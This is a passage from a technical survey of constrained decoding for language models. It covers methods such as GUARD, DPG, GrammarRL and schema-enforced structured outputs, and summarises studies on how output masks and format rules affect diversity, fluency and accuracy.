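For "amazing", GUARD's output was 0.633 nats from g. Kim and colleagues compared this with a simple method that lets the model write 29 tokens and, if "amazing" has not appeared, makes it the last token. This is close to what budget-aware masking would do. The simple method's output was 6.06 nats from g, almost the same as the 6.07 nats for the base model with no rule, because forcing the last token doesn't make any text with an earlier "amazing" more likely. Only about one text in 435 contains the word naturally, so nearly all the outputs just have it added at the end.

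Low divergence should also preserve variety, which Kim and colleagues measured with Self-BLEU and semantic similarity. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each output shares with other outputs from the same method, and semantic similarity compares the meanings of random pairs of outputs. Lower values on both mean more variety. The last column in the table comes from prompting the base model to follow the rule, without training, and discarding outputs that break it.

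| Rule and measure | Ideal distribution | GUARD | Prompting and redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing", Self-BLEU (four-word sequences) | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.193 |
| "Amazing", semantic similarity | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Happy ending, Self-BLEU (four-word sequences) | 0.458 | 0.469 | 0.621 |
| Happy ending, semantic similarity | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

GUARD's texts were nearly as varied as those of the ideal distribution under both rules.

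The training for "amazing" used 800,000 drafts. GUARD then saves about 433 drafts per text, so it makes up for the training drafts after roughly 1,850 texts. The break-even point in compute is later, because training also updates the weights. For a rule that applies to only a handful of texts, redrawing from the base model takes less compute.

The number of drafts also varies from one text to the next. At an acceptance rate of 41.6%, about one text in 217 needs more than ten drafts, and at 30.6%, about one in 39 does. A service with a strict time limit would need to draw several drafts in parallel or have a fallback. GUARD needs a new proposal for each new rule, whereas Ctrl-G can reuse its Markov model for any rule that an automaton can express.

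### Three ways to train the proposal

Prompting needs no training. Kim and colleagues put instructions such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" before the base model's input and sampled drafts. This raised the acceptance rate a lot for Gemma-2B and less for the smaller GPT-2, but the accepted texts were far from g. They tended to be generic and to use "amazing" near the start, and the same happened with "restaurant" and "world". Stories written under a happy-ending prompt turned cheerful abruptly, soon after the bad opening. The checker can't correct the early placement of "amazing", because it accepts the word anywhere in the text.

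Whether this distortion matters depends on which model counts as the base model. If a user asks for a text with a certain word, the request is already part of the prompt, and the ideal distribution should reflect it. The distortion matters more when the text should show no sign of the rule, for example when a developer generates training data that has to resemble ordinary text.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples directly trains the model to reduce KL(g‖p), and its accepted texts were closer to g than those from prompting. But few of the base model's samples pass the filter, so there were few training examples. The model also stopped improving as training moved it away from the base model that generated those examples.

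Distributional policy gradient (DPG) targets the same quantity. Its weights, g(y)/p(y), depend on Z, which is unknown in advance. DPG therefore estimates Z during training by averaging a(y)b(y)/p(y) over all drafts, counting failures as zero. This works because the expected value of that ratio over drafts from p is Z, the sum of a(y)b(y) over all texts.

Kim and colleagues got the best results by starting DPG with prompted texts, for which they drew 10,000 drafts. DPG then runs without the prompt, and its weights gradually correct the prompt's bias. On the "amazing" rule, for every fine-tuned proposal, this version produced one that had a higher acceptance rate and an output closer to g.

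A decoder can also correct a biased proposal afterwards by rejecting some valid drafts. One method accepts a valid draft with probability

min(1, g(y) / (k p(y))),

where a larger k brings the output closer to g but requires more drafts. The third proposal in the park table shows how expensive this can be. It writes valid "Prices" sentences 100 times too rarely, so exact correction needs k = 100 and about 100 drafts per text. That is ten times as many as the untrained base model needs for the same result.

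Kim and colleagues tried the method on a deliberately poor proposal, which was about 2 nats from g after redrawing. They tracked the divergence using only the position of "amazing" in the text, which understates it. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many drafts as plain redrawing, and cutting it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. A Markov chain method, which moves from one valid text to another at random, needed 10 and 50 times as many for the same reductions. It is therefore usually better to put the effort into training the proposal.

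### Training with the mask switched on

Redrawing wastes whole drafts. A mask avoids most of that waste but distorts the choice among valid texts. GrammarRL, which Tuccio and colleagues introduced in September 2026, keeps the mask and trains the model to choose better under it. The mask also applies during training, so the model learns only from valid candidates and the reward can mainly measure their quality. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker, most early candidates may fail, and the model learns little from those.

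For each training input x, the method does the following:

1. The model writes three candidates by sampling under the mask. Beam search under the same mask adds a fourth.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores every candidate y in two directions, without the mask. The direct score is the average log probability of y's tokens given x. The reverse score is the average log probability of x's tokens given y, using a prompt that asks the model to reconstruct the input.
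3. The program divides each score by its typical spread within a group and mixes the two with a weight λ, which is 0.5 by default.
4. It subtracts the average reward of the other three candidates from each candidate's reward. An update raises the probability of candidates with a positive result and lowers that of the others, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy.

After training, the model uses greedy decoding under the mask, so each output costs the same as before.

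The park example shows why the frozen model has to score candidates without the mask. Local masking makes valid "Prices" sentences nine times as common as valid "Children" sentences, because it hides how unlikely the "Prices" ending was. Without the mask, valid "Prices" sentences are only a tenth as common. Unmasked scores therefore tend to favour "Children", while masked scores would reward the mistake that training should remove.

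GrammarRL does not aim at g. Greedy decoding gives one answer per input, which suits tasks with a single correct answer but not those that need variety. GrammarRL also uses an ordinary local mask, so an output can still reach the token limit before it is complete.

### GrammarRL's results

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models of three sizes on three tasks. The first was to turn English sentences into glosses, which are written labels for signs in American Sign Language. The second was to assign research abstracts to a field and subfield, and the third was to extract the names of people, organisations and places from sentences. Glosses are scored with BLEU and the other two tasks with two versions of F1, all out of 100.

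| Task | Model | Mask, greedy | Mask, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Glosses | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
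| Names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat masked greedy decoding in every row, by 9.8 points on average. Beam search gained 6.1 points on average without training, but used about three times as much computation at generation time. Beam search beat GrammarRL on names at every model size. Its lead was 7 points with the 8B model, though the paper describes the lead as slight.

Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so they did not measure how much the results vary between runs. A program generated the glosses in the gloss dataset from the English text, so the scores are not evidence of usefulness to people who sign.

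A further test on the 1B model compared GrammarRL with three methods that generate ten candidates for every output. Reranking keeps the candidate with the best reverse score. Importance sampling also corrects the mask's proportions. Sequential Monte Carlo used handwritten checks during generation, for example that a name appears in the sentence. GrammarRL appears twice, first with the default λ and then with the λ that worked best on each task's test data, so the last row is slightly optimistic.

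| Method | Relative generation cost | Glosses | Abstracts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, greedy | 1 | 33.9 | 38.8 | 43.4 |
| Reranking | About 10 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 48.8 |
| Importance sampling | About 10 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | About 10 | 23.6 | Not tested | 57.8 |
| GrammarRL, λ = 0.5 | 1, plus training | 55.4 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| GrammarRL, best λ | 1, plus training | 55.9 | 41.5 | 62.1 |

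GrammarRL won clearly on glosses. It tied with sequential Monte Carlo on names at the default setting and won only with a tuned λ. Importance sampling and reranking won on abstracts. Abstracts are long, so the reverse score sharply separates good labels from bad ones. The sampling methods apply that score to the candidates for each abstract, while GrammarRL can only use what it learned from the score in training.

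This comparison does not show that training beats sampling in general, because all the methods used one small model and the sampling methods depended on the scores and checks that Tuccio and colleagues chose for them. Tuccio and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches by using the trained model as the proposal for a sampling method, which should then need fewer candidates.

### Why one score is not enough

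Training on each score alone produces a different kind of bad output. The direct score rewards text that is likely under the frozen model, and uninformative text is often likely. In the name task, an empty field is always valid. The untrained 1B model left empty 8.6% of the fields that should have contained a name. Training on the direct score alone raised this to 23.7%.

Training on the reverse score alone cut it to 2.1%, but F1 fell to 54.8, from 59.7 with the direct score, probably because the model filled fields with wrong names. In the gloss task, replacing the direct score with the reverse score reduced uninformative "X" labels from 115 to 51 per test set but increased stray "THERE" labels from 33 to 140.

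One gloss example shows how the direct score can fail. The untrained model began with "THE", to which it gave a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allowed only labels that begin with those letters, so the model had to write "THEREFORE", to which it gave a probability near zero. Beam search avoided this but replaced three content words with "X". The frozen model rated that output almost as likely as the correct answer (−1.02 against −0.98 per token), although its BLEU score was only 11, compared with 80 for GrammarRL's output. The reverse score was much lower for the beam search output, because three "X"s contain little information about the original sentence.

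Training with either score alone can make the model perform worse than no training. With the 1B model, performance on the abstract task fell from 38.4 to 28.8 with the direct score and to 30.9 with the reverse score. With the 8B model, the reverse score lowered performance on the name task from 75.2 to 59.7.

The default mixture beat masked greedy decoding in all nine cases, but using one score alone sometimes worked better. The direct score alone reached 86.1 on names with the 8B model, compared with 78.7 for the mixture, and the reverse score alone reached 62.2 on abstracts, compared with 56.0. A developer needs some labelled examples to tell which setting is best, so the method depends on labels more than the term "label-free" suggests. Its prompts also contained between one and 20 worked examples.

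GrammarRL needs new training whenever the grammar changes. Each run took about 5 to 18 hours on one H100 graphics processor. That is reasonable for a fixed format in heavy use, but it rules the method out for a service whose customers send a different schema with each request.

### Structured Outputs

A service of that kind has to train for schemas in general and enforce each one separately. OpenAI described this combination in August 2024, when it launched Structured Outputs. It had trained a version of GPT-4o to understand complicated JSON schemas, and then added a mask built from the developer's schema. Its own benchmark of complex schemas gave these results:

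| Model | Outputs that match the schema |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Under 40% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version, training only | 93% |
| The same GPT-4o version with the mask | 100% |

These models are long out of date. The first two rows do not isolate the effect of schema training, because GPT-4o differed from GPT-4 in many other ways. The last two rows compare the same model with and without the mask. A 7% failure rate is high for software, since a program that makes ten such calls would get valid outputs from all ten only 48% of the time.

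Training also limits the distortion that the mask can cause. With the trained model as the base model, let Z be the probability that it satisfies a given schema unaided. The ideal distribution g raises the probability of each valid text by a factor of 1/Z, and local masking never lowers it. No valid text can therefore be more than 1/Z times as probable under g as under the masked distribution q, so KL(g‖q) is at most log(1/Z). This limit is 0.07 nats for a schema that the model satisfies 93% of the time and 0.92 nats for one that it satisfies 40% of the time. The benchmark's 93% is an average, so the mask may still have caused noticeable distortion on the hardest schemas.

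With a 93% acceptance rate, redrawing would also have taken little compute, at 1.08 drafts per output on average. But it would have been slow for any schema that the model nearly always got wrong. The time masking takes is more predictable. In 2024, OpenAI's system took under 10 seconds to process a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one, and then reused the result for later requests.

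Leading providers still enforce schemas at generation time, though their models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic introduced its version as a public beta in November 2025. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same kind of enforcement for the inputs a model sends to tools. Google's *Structured outputs* guide describes how its Gemini models can produce output that follows a developer's schema.

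Customers who fine-tune a model may get weaker enforcement. OpenAI's Structured Outputs works with fine-tuned models, but it can't enforce text patterns, numeric ranges or list lengths for them. Customers have to teach the model those rules through training and check the results themselves.

Enforcement can also hide a failure that would be visible in free text. OpenAI warns that if the input has nothing to do with the schema, the model may invent values to fill the required fields. It advises developers to say in the prompt what the model should return in that case, such as empty values.

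## Measuring the cost in fluency and accuracy

Following a rule can make a model write worse or answer fewer questions correctly. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is and what causes it. The disagreement comes partly from how they score the outputs, because a rule can change a score without changing the quality of the text.

### How quality scores mislead

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It is exp(−L), where L is the average log probability of the text's tokens, so a text whose tokens each had a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, but averaging can hide a badly placed word. Suppose the base model gives one forced word a probability of 0.00001 and every other token a probability of 0.3. The forced word raises the perplexity of a 30-token text from 3.33 to 4.70, but the perplexity of a 300-token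 text only to 3.45. The probabilities also have to come from the unmasked model, because the mask gives a word a probability of 1 when it is the only one allowed, even if it fits badly.

Overlap scores such as BLEU compare an output with reference texts. If the rule requires words that the references also contain, inserting those words raises the score even when the sentence makes little sense. If people wrote the references without the rule in mind, a good output that follows the rule loses points for every change it requires. Overlap scores are more informative when the methods being compared follow the same rule about equally often, as several did on CommonGen.

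Human ratings depend on what the raters know. Someone who has not seen the park rule may mark a sentence down because the park seems irrelevant. Many studies now use a language model as the judge, but its scores may reflect the format instead of the content. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested this by asking five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A judge scored each text with and without its markup, and the two scores were mostly similar. The loss of about 5 to 16 points out of 100 when models wrote in LaTeX therefore came mainly from worse writing.

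To measure task accuracy, a program has to find the answer in each output and then mark it, and it can make mistakes at either step. Lee and colleagues found that their first program missed correct mathematical answers in some formats, which exaggerated the loss in accuracy, so they used a language model to compare answers instead. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that 10 of 23 apparent content errors were only differences in form, such as a missing full stop in "TechCorp Inc."

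Measured accuracy also depends on whether a right answer in the wrong format counts. Here, "answer accuracy" counts it, while "usable accuracy" also requires the output to pass the checker. When Galeone and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short prompt asking for JSON, its answer accuracy on school mathematics problems was 95.7%, but its usable accuracy was zero because it put every JSON object inside a formatted code block.

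### A fair comparison

Three runs on the same questions separate the cost of asking for a format from the cost of enforcing it:

1. The prompt contains only the question.
2. The prompt also describes the format, but nothing enforces it.
3. The prompt is the same as in the second run, and a mask enforces the format.

The change from run 1 to run 2 shows how asking the model to follow the rules affects fluency and accuracy, and the change from run 2 to run 3 shows the added effect of enforcing them. The model, sampling settings and token limit have to stay the same across all three runs. If the mask covers only the final answer, runs 2 and 3 should also start from the same reasoning.

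Many comparisons change more than the mask. Galeone and colleagues ran one test with a JSON mask but no format instructions, and 52.4% of Gemma's outputs were exact copies of one another. Usable accuracy ranged from 15% to 52% across three models. Because the models had to guess the format, these figures don't isolate the effect of masking. Lee and colleagues excluded masking without format instructions because it produces incoherent text.

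Even field names can change the result. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) used a schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The mask enforced the field name "steps" in one version and "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps" in another, where the prompt still described the short name. The model writes the field name before its contents, so the name can act as an instruction.

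On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the longer name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt also used the longer name, Llama's accuracy was 68.5%, so the mismatch between prompt and schema may have caused the drop. With the longer name, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 6.4 points under greedy decoding but lost 13.4 points under random sampling. On harder problems, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

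Le's results show that accuracy can move by 12 points when the structure and the mask's strictness stay the same, which is more than many of the disputed effects. They do not measure the effect of masking itself, because Le did not test the models without a mask. Le recommends reporting the prompt, schema, field names, decoding software and parsing rules together.

### The first evidence of lost reasoning

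*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether format rules harm reasoning. It tested several small models and concluded that stricter formats generally do more harm. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy, averaged over several prompts.

| Task | Ordinary text | Format instructions only | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
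| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

These figures only partly support the conclusion. The enforced schema is the strictest of the formats, yet it did slightly better than instructions alone on every task. Most of these differences were no larger than the variation between prompts.

Tam and colleagues also traced one of the losses to the order of the JSON fields. On the letter-joining task, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. A schema that requires "reason" first prevents this.

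Invalid syntax explains some of the other losses. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.5% in ordinary text to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and about 60% of its JSON on that task could not be parsed. GPT-3.5's drop from 76.0% to 49.3% is harder to explain this way, because almost all its JSON could be parsed. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

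### Grammars that leave no room to reason

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, give a theoretical reason why some grammars must reduce accuracy. Suppose the question is whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, and the grammar allows only the answers 0 and 1. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The grammar forces the model to answer with a single token.
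2. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of successive operations before each token, however large the network of streets is.
3. Computer scientists widely believe that no method with this limit can solve the route problem for every network.
4. If they are right, no standard language model can always answer correctly under this grammar.

A model that can write intermediate steps doesn't have this limit, because it can use the text as working memory. Banerjee and colleagues prove that extending the grammar to allow reasoning before the answer restores the lost ability. Their decoder, CRANE, leaves the reasoning unconstrained and applies the mask only to the parts that need a formal structure. On two symbolic reasoning benchmarks, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the methods they compared it with.

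The proof covers only grammars that leave no room for intermediate reasoning, so it does not predict a loss when a JSON schema has a free-text reasoning field before the answer. It also does not show how much accuracy a model loses on problems of ordinary size.

### Drafting before constraining

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, also separate reasoning from formatting. A model first writes an unconstrained draft. The same model or another one then receives the draft in its prompt and writes the final output under a mask. The table shows usable accuracy on GSM8K under a strict JSON schema.

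| Model size | Prompt only | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.5% | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 1.5B | 13.3% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| 7B | 80.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| 14B | 91.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

Reddy and colleagues explain the gain through feasible mass, the total probability of the allowed tokens. Once the prompt contains a finished draft, an opening bracket is a much more natural next step than it was before. The divergence of the masked output q from the base model is

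KL(q‖a) = the average, over masked texts, of Σ log(1/Mₜ),

where Mₜ is the feasible mass at step t. Reddy and colleagues call this the "projection tax". A draft that raises the feasible mass lowers the tax.

A high tax is sometimes unavoidable, and it does not always distort the choice among valid texts. In the park example, the tax is 4.16 nats, but any method that always obeys the rule incurs at least 2.31. If every valid output must start with `{`, forcing that token raises the probability of all valid outputs by the same factor, however unlikely the token was. Reddy and colleagues also argue that forcing an unlikely beginning makes the model's later predictions less reliable.

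Their measurements do not settle whether feasible mass explains the gain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, feasible mass correlated with correctness across individual drafts (0.71). But the model whose feasible mass rose the most did not gain the most accuracy. Drafting raised the 1B model's feasible mass from 0.46 to 0.82 but its accuracy by only 6 points, while it raised the 1.5B model's feasible mass from 0.67 to 0.78 and its accuracy by nearly 20 points.

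A draft also contains the worked solution, which may matter more. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find x if 3(2x − 1) = 81. The answer is 14, but the masked model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. The required format had only an answer field, so CRANE's explanation fits this mistake at least as well. In further tests on four models, the second stage preserved the right answer for 73–84% of correct drafts and corrected at most 3.3% of wrong ones. Draft quality therefore largely limits the final accuracy.

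Part of drafting's advantage comes from producing more text. When both stages shared a limit of 600 tokens, drafting raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 14.0% to 17.4%, whereas in the main test it raised accuracy from 15.0% to 38.2%. For the 7B model, drafting added only about 13% to the total time for masking when the questions ran in batches.

### The prompt or the mask?

Lee and colleagues ran the fair comparison described above on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered answer accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy changed significantly, up or down, in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the change was already present without the mask.

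One reason may be that asking for a format shortens the visible reasoning. About 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the corresponding free-text outputs. The answers that changed most in length, in either direction, were also the most likely to change from right to wrong.

Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their test on MATH-500, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. But that test measured answer accuracy, not usable accuracy. The table below adds the usable accuracy they report elsewhere for models with JSON instructions and no mask. The prompts appear to have been the same, based on their descriptions, but the paper does not confirm this.

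| Model size | No format requested, any format counts | JSON requested, any format counts | JSON requested, only valid JSON counts | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

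The last two columns are almost the same. The mask greatly reduced the number of right answers, but most of the lost ones had been in outputs that a program that requires JSON could not read, so masking did no harm for that use. It did discard many good answers that someone could have used by reformatting the outputs afterwards, and drafting recovers some of these.

Lee and colleagues also counted right answers in invalid outputs. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while answer accuracy fell slightly. If validity and correctness were independent, the share of outputs that were both valid and correct would have risen from about 32% to 51%.

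In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (October 2026) tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and attributed most of the loss to changed prompts and output formats. Where a model reasons can affect accuracy far more than the mask does. On a task of joining the last letters of four names, with a mask in both runs, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when it had to reason inside the JSON and 65.2% when it could reason in ordinary text first.

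Masking matched or beat free generation when the prompt and expected format were the same. Nguyen and colleagues separated the effect of enforcing JSON from the effect of also enforcing a known fact about the answer, that it has exactly four letters. The models in the table reasoned in ordinary text and then gave the answer in JSON.

| Model | No mask | JSON enforced | JSON and four letters enforced |
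|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Enforcing JSON changed little because these models already wrote it correctly. The length rule helped because it ruled out specific mistakes. In one case, a model found the letters a, a, d and y but wrote "aaday", which the mask changed to "aady".

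Some of the paper's larger gains come from strict scoring. When Gemma 2 9B had to put its reasoning and answer in one JSON object, masking raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 0% to 86.7%. Almost none of its unmasked outputs passed the format check, and Nguyen and colleagues counted even correct JSON inside a code block as a failure.

### Why masking cannot lower usable accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer that satisfies the rule. Write y\* for that answer. By the formula for local masking given earlier, its probability under the mask is

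q(y\*) = a(y\*) / (M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ).

Each feasible mass is at most 1, so the product is at most 1 and q(y\*) is at least a(y\*). q(y\*) is strictly larger than a(y\*) if the mask removes any token with positive probability while generating y\*.

The proof holds the model, prompt, expected format and reasoning fixed. It assumes that the rule allows y\* exactly as the marker expects it, and that the mask always leaves at least one token with positive probability. The first assumption fails if the marker expects "14.0" but the rule allows only whole numbers. In a test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues blocked the words "Positive" and "Negative" and made the models choose from words such as "Good" and "Bad". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. The theorem does not cover this case, because the mask removed the expected answers.

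The same inequality holds for every valid text, including one with reasoning inside its JSON. Summing it over all texts that are both correct and valid shows that usable accuracy under sampling cannot fall, even if the reasoning is not fixed. Under greedy decoding, an output that is already valid without the mask does not change, because each of its tokens was the most probable one and remains so under the mask.

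A measured fall in usable accuracy therefore means something besides the mask changed, or chance affected the result. In the GSM8K results from Reddy and colleagues, the 14B model fell from 91.1% to 86.4%. Possible causes include a different prompt or a mask that rejects some valid JSON layouts.

The theorem is compatible with the distortion described earlier, as the park example shows. Suppose the correct answer is a valid sentence that opens with "Children", and every masked sentence is completed.

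| Output | No mask | Local masking | Ideal constrained distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid "Children" sentence (correct) | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.909 |
| Valid "Prices" sentence (wrong) | 0.009 | 0.900 | 0.091 |
| Invalid sentence | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

Masking raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.09 to 0.10, as the theorem requires. The ideal distribution would raise it to 0.91, so masking achieves only a small part of the possible gain. Nearly all the probability that the mask removes from invalid sentences goes to valid but wrong ones.

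This can matter in practice even though the theorem holds, because the theorem compares single attempts and does not account for retries. Without a mask, 91% of the valid outputs are correct, and a program can detect invalid outputs and try again. With the mask, only 10% of the valid outputs are correct, and the program cannot identify the incorrect ones.

### Valid structure with wrong content

Chavan's September 2026 study measures structure and content separately. It tests five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt and writing function calls. The content score checks extracted values and, for function calls, whether the right functions and required parameters are present. The masked results below use XGrammar.

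| Model | Valid structure, no mask | Valid structure, mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Masking fixed every structural error and many content errors. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", and the mask made them write numbers. The masked 1B model beat the unmasked 3B model on content, though masking improved the 3B model too.

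A mask cannot make a model do a task it has misunderstood. One prompt required a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B only ever wrote the search call. The output was still valid because the schema asked for at least one call. Chavan concludes that the remaining content errors depend on model size, but the evidence is limited. There were only 14 tasks, and this one prompt accounts for the smallest model's entire shortfall under the mask.

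A failed output also got full marks on the content score. On the same prompt, Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls with all their parameters, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### Side effects of training

A mask affects only the outputs it is applied to, and a developer can switch it off. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so it can reduce fluency or accuracy even where the rule does not apply.

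KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model has drifted from the base model. In the park example, the reinforcement-learning optimum is 1.59 nats from the base model at β = 0.25 and 2.31 nats at β = 0.1. The model must change that much to follow the rule so often. But at β = 0.1, a model that cannot tell when the rule applies would open only 9% of ordinary sentences with "Prices", compared with 90% before training. Developers should therefore also measure the divergence on prompts without the rule, where the ideal value is zero.

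A model can lose variety with little added divergence. A model that never opens with the subject "Prices" but otherwise follows the ideal distribution is 2.41 nats from the base model, only 0.10 more than the minimum. Variety therefore needs its own test, such as the Self-BLEU comparison that Kim and colleagues used. Quality also needs its own test, because in experiments by Yoon and colleagues, training with checkers raised rule satisfaction while the average quality rating fell by about a third.

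Training can also affect how well a model works in particular formats. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues asked them for structured output without a mask. Training on such output may be the reason, but outsiders cannot check because the companies have not released the weights.

GPT-5.4 nano did very badly when the service enforced a format other than JSON. With an enforced XML grammar on mathematics problems, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano had scored 86.7% with the same prompt. It often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. Without enforcement, GPT-5.4 nano's XML answers were only 2.7 points less accurate than its ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.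 The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this. Running the same unrelated tasks and formats before and after a single training run would test for forgotten skills more directly.

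## When the rule conflicts with what the model prefers

A rule does little harm when the model would mostly have followed it anyway, but it causes problems when it allows only text that the model would rarely write. The feasible mass, or total probability of the allowed tokens, measures this conflict. In the park example, suppose again that each sentence passes or fails on a single token near the end. The feasible mass at that token is 0.9 after "Children" but only 0.01 after "Prices", where the model would have broken the rule 99 times in 100.

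### Logging the feasible mass

A masking decoder already computes the feasible mass to rescale the probabilities, so recording it adds almost no computation. A useful log also includes the chosen token's probability before masking and the most probable token that the mask blocked. The blocked token often shows why the rule and the model conflict. For example, if the mask keeps blocking a space before an equals sign, the rule is probably too strict about spacing.

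A single low value can be harmless, as when every valid output has to begin with the same bracket. Whether the feasible mass recovers matters more. If it is 0.01 at the first of ten tokens and 0.98 at the other nine, the product is 0.0083, and the model has settled into the format. If it is 0.3 at all ten tokens, the product is about 1,400 times lower, even though no single value looks alarming. In that case, the model would probably have chosen a disallowed token at every step without the rule.

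A developer can also use the product to find texts that masking makes too common. By the formulas given earlier, local masking multiplies a valid text's correct probability by Z divided by this product, where Z is the base model's satisfaction rate. For "Prices" sentences, the result is 9.9. The developer can estimate Z from a sample of unmasked outputs and then look for texts whose product is far below it.

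The warning can come late. In the park example, the feasible mass drops only at the ending, when the decoder can't change the opening without backtracking. The log also doesn't flag a wrong answer that satisfies the rule and has high probability under the model.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* uses a related measure, the average negative log probability per token, computed without the mask. A token's probability before masking is the feasible mass times its probability after masking, so the measure reflects both the pressure from the rule and how improbable the chosen token was among those allowed. The study compared programs that six models wrote with and without a mask. At a temperature of 0.1, where sampling is nearly greedy, the masked programs were significantly less probable on 22% of problems and more probable on only 2%. Programs that ran out of time or tokens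 were extremely improbable. On problems that a model solved both with and without the mask, the two sets of programs were about equally probable.

### Three sets of texts

The same study explains these conflicts by comparing three sets: the programs a model is likely to write, the programs the rule allows, and the programs that are valid in the target language. The comparison also works for other tasks if the third set contains the texts the task needs.

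| Does the model tend to write it? | Does the rule allow it? | Does the task need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No conflict |
| Yes | No | No | The rule removes a mistake |
| Yes | No | Yes | The rule blocks a good text |
| Yes | Yes | No | A bad text passes |
| No | Yes | Yes | A good text is possible but rare |

"Children play in the park!" belongs in the third row if the author never meant to forbid exclamation marks. The study defines alignment as the number of texts in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. Nobody can list these sets for a real language, so the ratio can't be calculated, but it is a way to think about the problem.

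Whether a rule suits a task depends partly on the model, because a rule that is too strict does no harm if the model never writes what the rule excludes. Suppose a project accepts Java 25 but the rule allows only the older Java 8. The rule doesn't hinder a model trained only on Java 8, but it repeatedly blocks newer features that a model trained on later versions would otherwise write.

### An early word that leads into a trap

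Tuccio and colleagues illustrate one kind of conflict with a grammar that forbids the words the model rates most probable, such as "great" and "huge". Of the remaining words, greedy decoding picks "real", which leads to "real disaster" instead of the correct output, "major success".

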